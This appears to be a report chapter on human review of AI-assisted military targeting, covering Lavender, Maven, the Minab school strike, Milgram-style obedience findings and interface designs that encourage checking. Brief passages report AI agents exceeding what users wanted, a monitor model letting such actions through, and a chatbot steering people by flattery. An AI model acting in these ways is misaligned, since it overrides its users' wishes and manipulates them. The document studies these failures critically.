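The best-known report of rushed military review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that early in the war, the army let them approve a marked man for attack after about 20 seconds of review, which they spent mainly confirming that he was male.

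The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer said the number of names depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and another said that superiors kept demanding more targets.

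The Israeli army denied this account. It told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's directives.

These accounts are partly compatible, because the army described what its rules required, while the officers reported what they did. An analyst can break a rule requiring independent verification by checking only the target's sex. But the two sides disagree about what Lavender was for, and outsiders cannot settle that without the system's records. The 20-second figure comes from a few people's recollections of one kind of target in one period, and is not a measured average for the Israeli army.

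If the officers' description is accurate, the content of the check is more troubling than its length. Confirming that a target is male can catch some errors, such as when a suspect has passed his phone to his wife, but not the much larger problem of a man wrongly identified as a militant. An officer who spent ten minutes on the same check would approve him too. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at evidence that could reveal the mistake.

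A longer review would have been feasible. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending another five minutes on each would have taken about 3,080 more hours, or roughly three weeks for 20 analysts working 50 hours a week. Some names would have needed far longer, and the army was in a hurry after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But a state with a large intelligence service could have found 20 more analysts if it had considered these checks important enough.

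### Maven in the Iran war

US forces have faced the same problem with Maven, a system made by the technology company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources, and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, such as Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

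The 5,000 is the number of targets the system can process, not the number of strikes. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2025, gave a figure closer to the number of actual attacks. According to Lyngaas, he said the command's system could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours and that his successor was using it against Iran. He also said the difficulty of finding targets had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. When software removes that limit, the next limit is how quickly people can review the targets.

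Manson also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. Eventually he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had chosen them. His change of mind resembles the loop of skipped checks that Parasuraman and Manzey described. This is one soldier's experience, and Manson's account does not establish how many of the targets he accepted were wrong or whether someone else checked them later.

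According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, and it equals the time per decision only if one person makes all the decisions, one after another. If 20 commanders shared the work around the clock, each would have almost half an hour per strike. Staff can also prepare a strike on a fixed building weeks before a war. Nobody can calculate how long reviewers spent on each target without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when.

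Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both can be right, since a commander may make every decision and still lack the time to check whether a listed target has been correctly identified.

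### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

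The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike or published the Pentagon's investigation. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but in October senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

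The best-supported finding is that the targeting data was old. The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. US Central Command, which conducted the attack, set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary military inquiry that Human Rights Watch (2026) describes.

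Bloomberg found that at least one American analyst had recorded the change as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database alerts about severely outdated intelligence to approve strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of its sources said they did so for "expediency". Citing the same report, Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. Many fixed sites, including the one in Minab, still had old records when the war began.

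Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved the teams in planning. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have identified the school.

The role of AI is much less certain. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why the staff expected this. If the account is right, the staff made an omission error. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

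The reports blame two failures. Officials told Bloomberg that staff waited for a warning that Maven never gave, while CNN reported that commanders had warnings and set them aside. Both could have happened, since different people may have used different software at different stages. Better warnings would help only with the first failure. To avoid the second, commanders needed time to act on the warnings they had, or a rule against approving a strike until someone had acted on them. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to two Pentagon databases, MIDB and its AI-powered successor, MARS.

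Nobody has shown that the strike would have been avoided without AI. The United States made a similar mistake long before Maven existed. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. The embassy had moved to the bombed site in 1996, but the databases that should have prevented the attack still gave its old address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike.

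AI may have contributed to the disaster in Minab by speeding up targeting. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of this work to several minutes. But they blamed the shortage of time on the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming attack, in which US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The software made that order easier to carry out, but using it did not require commanders to skip the checks.

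The missing check might have been quick. Comparing 1,000 targets with recent satellite images, at five minutes each, would have taken about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours each for ten analysts. Some sites would have needed more study. Although the school may have been less obvious in a long list than it seems in hindsight, its painted walls and play markings had been visible for years.

Commanders also had less reason to hurry with a fixed building than with a missile launcher that could drive away. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and leaving out a real naval headquarters would have made that harder. That disadvantage has to be weighed against the harm of striking a building whose record was more than ten years old.

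In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". This finding about verification does not depend on whether AI put the school on the list.

### Whether AI can free time for harder judgments

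Automation could also ease time pressure if people spent the time it saves on the decisions that most need it. The War on the Rocks essay imagines a militant commander hiding near an important cultural site while he takes part in secret ceasefire talks. A strike on him may be lawful and still destroy the talks. Software can estimate the blast damage, but a person has to decide whether killing him is worth the political harm. The essay proposes helping commanders with such questions by using AI to find relevant precedents and generate arguments against each recommendation. It reports no test of the idea and acknowledges that questioning the AI's reasoning could use up the time saved.

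Medicine provides better evidence. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This reduced the number of readings by about 44 per cent, and the radiologists found more cancers. The trial shows that software can direct people's attention to the cases that benefit most from it. The trial did not measure whether the radiologists spent the time they saved on difficult cases.

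Anthropic has tried letting a second AI model handle most approvals for AI agents. In test results published in March 2026, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That might be better than a tired user who approves everything, but the error rate may still be too high for actions such as deleting files without a backup.

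Palantir has made a similar change to Maven since the Minab strike. According to a person familiar with the work, new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some. This is an anonymous claim about a company's own product, with no published detection rate or count of false alarms. If most of the new warnings are irrelevant, officers may learn to dismiss them as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

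Saving time does not guarantee a longer review. If software doubles the minutes each officer has for checking but multiplies nominations by five, the time per nomination still falls by 60 per cent. An army can also use the time saved to employ fewer people. Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 had been moving data rather than checking targets, and the army could have reassigned some of them to checking.

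## Distance from the people affected and the sense of responsibility

Even a reviewer who has enough time may check carelessly if the people a mistake would harm don't seem real to her, or if the decision doesn't feel like her own. Either problem can occur without the other, though writers on remote warfare often treat them as one. A surgeon who decides from scans whether a patient in another hospital should have his leg amputated may feel fully responsible for him without ever meeting him. A sniper can see his target's face through the scope and still feel that the officer who ordered the shot is responsible for the death.

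Psychological distance is how remote the affected people seem to the decision-maker in space, time, sensory detail or causal steps. The targeting officer in the invented headquarters is distant in all of these ways from the people in the building. They are hundreds of kilometres away, the strike is tomorrow, he knows them only as a mark on a map, and someone else will drop the bomb.

### Milgram's near and distant victims

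In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man an electric shock for every wrong answer the man gave, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, including four in which Milgram changed how close the man was to the volunteer.

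| Where the man was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, silent | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the volunteer holding his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Obedience hardly changed when volunteers could hear the man through the wall, but it fell when he was in the room. The further drop when they had to hold his hand on the plate could be due to chance. Moving him into the room changed several things at once. The volunteer could see him suffer and knew that the man could see who was causing it, and we can't tell from the results which mattered more.

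In a little-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the man in the next room was the volunteer's friend or relative, and only 3 of 20 volunteers continued to the highest shock. The physical distance was the same as when the man was a stranger.

Another version kept the volunteer at the same distance from the victim but had him read out the questions while someone else pressed the lever, and 37 of 40 volunteers (92.5 per cent) continued to the end. A staff officer who adds a building to a target list for someone else to approve is in a similar position. Obedience also depended on how close the authority was. When the experimenter left the room and told volunteers to carry on alone, only 9 of 40 did so to the end. A targeting officer often has his commander beside him and the people in the building far away, and both conditions increased obedience in the experiments.

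Some of Milgram's volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reports, from an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, that in 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Such doubts could distort the comparison between near and distant victims. Volunteers could more easily suspect that a voice from the next room was a recording than doubt a man writhing in a chair, so some who obeyed at a distance may simply have thought that nobody was in pain.

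In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris defend the experiments. They found that volunteers who obeyed and volunteers who refused reported very similar levels of belief in the shocks, and they count 20 replications around the world. But according to the British Psychological Society, two other researchers listened to 91 interviews recorded after the sessions and found that most volunteers doubted anyone had come to serious harm. Both findings may be right, since a volunteer could believe the shocks hurt without believing they did lasting damage. Volunteers might also have played down the harm to excuse themselves.

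Obedient volunteers in Milgram's experiments did not carry out the whole procedure. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of tapes from 136 sessions, which compared what volunteers did with the five steps the experimenter had taught them for each shock. Volunteers who went to 450 volts skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 per cent of their shocks, most often by reading the next question aloud while the man being tested was screaming and could not have heard it. But they always pressed the lever. An officer who stops reading the evidence but keeps clicking "approve" is doing much the same thing. The tapes don't show whether the volunteers were trying to drown out the screams or were too upset to follow the rules.

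### Killing by remote control

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) directly tested how remoteness affects killing, using ladybirds. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they showed more than 300 students a machine that seemed to grind up insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and had to send at least two into the machine, but could send in all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched and heard it over a video link. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died.

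Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than remote students did. Whether the remote students believed the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country made little difference. This suggests that moving a targeting officer from a base 500 kilometres away to one 5,000 kilometres away would not matter much, and that live video and sound do not fully replace being there.

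CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) also reports that students who killed more had fewer negative emotions, by their own account. Killing may have become easier with repetition, or the students who minded least may have killed most. The students were killing harmless insects for no important reason, and they had no wrong recommendation to catch. The experiment measured willingness to kill, which is only part of what determines how well someone reviews a strike.

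### Drone crews who watch their targets

Drone crews are thousands of kilometres from the people they kill, but see them in detail. *The Distance Paradox*, an article about British Reaper drone crews, calls this "visual intimacy". According to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), American crews have to keep watching after a strike, and may see survivors carried away bleeding and bodies gathered into blankets.

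Researchers have measured how many drone crew members show signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014). A later survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event live. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, cites a higher figure for US Army operators.

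| Group | Share with PTSD or matching symptoms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone operators, medical records | Under 1% | Cited by Chappelle and colleagues |
| Air Force drone operators, anonymous survey | 4.3% | Chappelle and colleagues |
| Air Force drone crew who had witnessed a traumatic event | 6.15% | *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* |
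| Army drone operators, over 24 months | 8.2% | Cited by *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* |
| Military personnel returning from deployment | 10–18% | Cited by Chappelle and colleagues |

The review concludes that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and sometimes more common. But the Air Force figure of 4.3 per cent is not clearly above the rate for American adults, about 3.5 per cent in any year, although the two figures come from different methods. Only 49 per cent of the operators answered the 2014 survey. If those who didn't answer had symptoms twice as often, the true figure would be about 6.5 per cent, still below the range for people back from deployment. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), a smaller study, found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41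 Israeli drone operators were below the levels used for diagnosis.

Much of the strain on drone crews is linked to their working hours rather than to killing. In an Air Force survey reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots described high stress, which researchers linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. Chappelle and colleagues also found that symptoms were more common among operators who worked more than 50 hours a week.

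The 2019 survey, however, found that symptoms were also more likely among crew who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or had more often felt they shared responsibility for bystanders' injuries or deaths. People with PTSD may remember more such events or blame themselves more, so the survey cannot establish which came first. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people thousands of kilometres away feel nothing about those they harm.

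These surveys weaken the claim that distance protects people from the consequences of killing, but they do not disprove the claim that distance makes killing easier, because they measured symptoms afterwards rather than willingness to fire. A pilot might find it easy to fire and still have nightmares for years. To test the second claim, researchers would need to know whether the pilot would have refused the same strike if he had been standing in the street.

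A drone pilot's experience is also not a good guide to a targeting officer's, because the officer may approve a building without ever seeing anyone enter it, and move on to the next one before the bomb lands. With so little detail, the officer may also fill in the missing information in a way that favours the strike. In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage.

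### Interfaces as moral buffers

In papers from 2004 and 2006, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that the interface of a weapon or decision-support system can become a moral buffer, meaning a device or procedure that lets people feel less responsible for harm they take part in. A screen of symbols hides the people affected. If the software also proposes an answer, the operator can blame the software, as when an officer who clicks "approve" tells himself that it chose the building. This is especially so if he sees the software as a legitimate authority, as Milgram's volunteers saw the experimenter.

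A moral buffer could affect the officer's decision as well as how he feels afterwards. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that someone who acts on his own judgment must bear the regret if the decision goes wrong, whereas someone who follows a machine can share the blame with it and with the commanders who authorised its use. He may therefore follow a recommendation he doubts. Cummings drew her argument from earlier psychology and did not show experimentally that officers approve more wrong targets when an interface makes them feel less responsible.

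Experiments have tested a related feeling, the sense of agency, or the feeling of causing what happens. Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) let students give each other real, painful shocks in return for small payments. In some rounds a student chose freely whether to give a shock, and in others the experimenter told her what to do. Each time she pressed a key, a tone followed after a fraction of a second, and she estimated the delay. People usually judge this delay to be shorter when they press a key voluntarily than when someone else moves their finger. The students judged it to be longer when they acted under orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency.

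The measure is indirect, because estimates of a delay can also change with attention, and a student may pay less attention to the tone when someone is giving her orders. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of Caspar's book, adds that brain scans show different patterns when people give shocks under orders than when they give them freely. But a weaker sense of agency does not have to weaken the sense of responsibility, since an officer can feel that he has little control over events and still believe he should answer for the result.

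Caspar and colleagues (2020) ran similar tests in the Belgian armed forces. They found that working in a strict hierarchy was associated with a weaker sense of agency, even when people chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one. The study compared different groups, so the officers may have differed before their training.

Automation can have a similar effect when nobody gives orders. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) asked people to supervise a simulated aircraft and estimate the delay between their action and its result. Participants judged the delay to be longer as the automation did more.

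A recommendation is weaker than an order. Across three versions of Milgram's experiment in which nobody in charge ordered volunteers to raise the voltage, only 12 of 100 went to the maximum. An officer whose commander really leaves the choice to him may therefore feel more responsible than Caspar's students did. If the commander expects him to approve fifty targets by evening, the software's recommendation becomes more like an order.

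### Cheating through a machine

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied whether people are less honest when they delegate a task to a machine. In 13 studies, more than 8,000 participants did tasks such as reporting die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave an AI system explicit rules, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to choose a goal for the AI, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 per cent were honest.

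Setting a goal for the machine let participants profit from a lie without telling or ordering one. They knew roughly what the machine would do but did not have to state it. The sums were small and nobody was hurt, so people might behave better when lives are at stake.

Köbis's participants gave instructions to a machine, whereas a reviewer receives a machine's proposal, so the findings apply more directly to the people who configure a targeting system. A commander who wants more strikes might hesitate to tell an officer to approve attacks on men who are probably civilians, but find it easier to ask a programmer to lower the confidence level at which the software lists someone as a militant. The officer then receives more wrong nominations, though nobody has explicitly ordered him to accept any of them.

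### Who gets the blame

Reviewers may feel too little responsibility when making a decision and still receive too much of the blame for it afterward. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame for an accident, even after having little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

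An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the collision but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have watched the road, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and had designed the system so that only she could prevent the collision.

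In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues for holding people responsible for machines they don't directly control. When an F/A-18 fighter takes off from an aircraft carrier, its computer sets the angle of climb. The navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because their input makes a crash more likely, but the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that assign responsibility for autonomous systems to commanders and operators, as they already do when ships run aground.

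Kahn's example and Elish's argument are compatible if responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have done. The navy asks the pilot to monitor the launch, and he has the training and instruments to do so. An officer with 20 seconds and a map reference cannot find out who is inside a building. If he approves a wrong strike, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that time limit and withheld the evidence. He is still responsible for anything he could have noticed, and for not reporting that the review was a formality.

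The prospect of blame can influence a review. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed the advice than if he had rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has a reason to accept an AI's recommendation of standard care, whether or not it suits the patient.

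Other decisions may attract more criticism when AI is involved. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments in which 5,837 participants judged doctors' decisions about dying patients, most of them unconscious. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The gap remained when the AI only recommended the decision.

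The gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, actively ended the patient's life (for example, with a lethal injection), or removed a respirator at the patient's own request. Participants therefore did not object to AI in all medical decisions, or even in all decisions that led to death. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's autonomy matters. They also found that participants saw the AI as less competent and harder to understand, which partly explained the gap.

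These were judgments by observers, who did not have to make the decision or live with its consequences. But a doctor who expects the patient's family to react the same way may be reluctant to follow an AI's advice to withdraw treatment, even when the advice is right. Fear of blame can lead reviewers to approve too many recommendations or reject too many, depending on which mistake would be easier to defend in their setting.

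### Does distance make the review worse?

Distance could make a review worse by making mistakes feel less serious. Suppose, as before, that a wrong strike does twenty times as much harm as rejecting a correct nomination, but the officer treats it as only four times as bad because the people in the building seem remote to him. The confidence he needs before approving a strike falls from about 95 per cent to 4/5, or 80 per cent. Since the software is right 90 per cent of the time, every nomination now seems to meet that threshold without further evidence.

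Checking also seems less worthwhile to him. A check that prevents 1.6 units of harm on average, as in the earlier example, seems to him to prevent only 0.32 units, which is less than the half-unit burden of checking. He stops checking and approves the whole list, although he can still recognise a farmhouse as well as before.

Too little distance can also cause harm. A surgeon who knows her patient well may hesitate to amputate a foot that is killing him. Closeness would then make her more likely to veto correct recommendations. Milgram's experiments could not show this harm because stopping was always right in them, so greater reluctance always led to better behaviour.

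The experiments on lethal decisions give the idea mixed support. Holbrook's participants usually gave in to the robot even though they had seen pictures of children and strike damage. The pictures may have made them more careful, but every participant saw them, so there was no comparison group. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, were more reluctant when expected collateral damage was high, so people can take distant civilians into account without seeing them.

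In the study by Dobos and colleagues, AI labels had no detectable effect on the Australian cadets. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, who watched people through a camera and fired by clicking a mouse. The distance was the same for everyone, so the study cannot show whether cadets standing at the checkpoint would have treated the labels differently.

In 2008, Yehonatan Turner and Irith Hadas-Halpern presented an experiment that tried to make patients seem less distant to radiologists by showing a photograph of the patient's face alongside each scan. The researchers picked scans on which the radiologists had reported unexpected findings, and showed them the same scans three months later without the photograph. This time the radiologists failed to report about 80 per cent of those findings. The photograph may have made them look harder, but some decline was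 likely even with it, because the researchers had chosen scans on which the radiologists had been unusually thorough the first time.

No published experiment appears to have varied both the distance from the people affected and the accuracy of AI advice. The idea that distance leads reviewers to accept wrong recommendations is therefore still a plausible inference from separate studies. It is hard to test because moving reviewers closer usually gives them better evidence too. Live video of the farmhouse makes the family more real to the officer, but it also shows him signs that civilians live there, such as washing on the line. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some officers a portrait of a family who might live there, with nothing in it to indicate whether the building is a farmhouse or a command post. If those officers caught more wrong nominations without refusing more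 right ones, the improvement would have to come from how they used the evidence they already had.

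## Interface designs that change how recommendations are checked

Showing a family portrait beside a target would be a small change to an officer's screen. Researchers have tested other changes, such as temporarily hiding the recommendation, explaining it or attaching a warning. Most participants had little at stake, and some experiments reported how often people followed wrong advice but left out how often they rejected correct advice.

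### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing designs make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation. One such design shows a targeting officer images of a farmhouse and has him enter what he thinks it is before he sees the software's label, so the label cannot be the starting point for his judgment. If he enters "farm" and then learns that the software has labelled the building a command post, the disagreement gives him a reason to look again.

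Some forensic laboratories have a similar rule, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner records what she sees in the crime-scene mark before looking at the suspect's print. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes an expanded version for experts who assess people's mental health for the courts. It argues that experts need such outside procedures because being aware of their own biases is not enough.

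*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. It showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Participants saw the suggestion at once in the ordinary designs, while in the forcing designs they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

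| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs raised the share of wrong suggestions that people detected from 36 to 52 per cent. But many of the people who refused a wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient, and they still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a simple wait.

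Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people refuse more correct suggestions. The averages imply that the false veto rate rose from about 28 to 33 per cent. If officers in the invented headquarters responded similarly, they would stop 16 more of the 100 wrong strikes and 45 more of the 900 right ones. If a wrong strike counts as twenty units of harm and a lost target as one, that prevents 320 units of harm and adds 45. The gain depends on that ratio and on officers responding like the study's participants, who were paid $2.50 to assess meals.

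Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an army that chose an interface based on its officers' preferences might choose a bad one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can reduce performance.

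The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 nominations adds up to 500 minutes, a full working day for one of the headquarters' ten officers. Suppose that recording a judgment first lengthens a five-minute check to seven minutes, and that the officers approve whatever they have no time to check. They would check 714 nominations a day instead of 1,000, and each check would have to expose 84 per cent of errors instead of 60 to stop as many wrong strikes as before. In general, a design that makes checks 40 per cent longer has to make them at least 40 per cent better at exposing errors, unless the officers have time to spare.

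Newer experiments have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, for example by flattering them. Without protection, participants followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. When a second program warned them as the chatbot tried to manipulate them, the figure fell to 53.7 per cent. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no improvement over having no protection.

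The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites another 2026 experiment, by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not protect people from a biased AI's advice on mental health emergencies.

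In targeting, if the officer's queue contains only buildings that the software has nominated, he knows its answer even when the label is hidden, a problem that the meal experiment did not have. To avoid this, the army would have to mix in buildings that the software did not nominate, and adding one for every nomination would double his work. Even if the officer first forms his own judgment, he may not keep it, as Holbrook's experiment showed.

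### Explanations that make checking easier

Another design shows the reviewer why the software made its recommendation. The reviewer might see the label "command post" with the two intercepted calls and the vehicle tracks that contributed most to it. If the reasons are poor, the reviewer should be able to see that and reject the recommendation.

Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect when they asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. A stated reason can make an answer seem well considered to someone who does not examine the reason, and examining it properly may take as much work as answering the question without help.

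Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether that effort is the problem. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

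On small and medium mazes, showing participants a drawing of the route made no detectable difference. On the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve, participants who saw the drawing followed fewer wrong suggestions and got more answers right. Participants who instead received the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", had to trace it themselves and did no better than people who received no explanation.

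This fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, *w* × *s* × *Cw* > *k*. An explanation helps if it lowers *k*, the effort of checking, or raises *s*, the chance that the check exposes an error. The drawn route lowered *k* on the large mazes, which had been hard to check, but the list of directions still took a lot of effort to check. In another experiment, the researchers raised *Cw* instead by paying 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct answer, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions.

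In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the suggested route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. That suggests people will refuse an answer when they can see that it is wrong. But a designer can mark an error for the reviewer only if some part of the system can already detect it, and a program that could detect the crossed wall could also have rejected the route without asking anyone.

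Mazes are also unusually easy to check because everything that decides the answer is on the screen. The officer's screen, by contrast, may show two real intercepted calls and real vehicle tracks, but not that the vehicles belong to a farmer. The explanation could accurately describe how the software reached a wrong answer and still make soldiers less averse to the software, as explanations did in *Black Box Warfare*.

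One design gives the reviewer the case against the recommendation as well as the case for it. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right about 75 per cent of the time. Half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. Reading these arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

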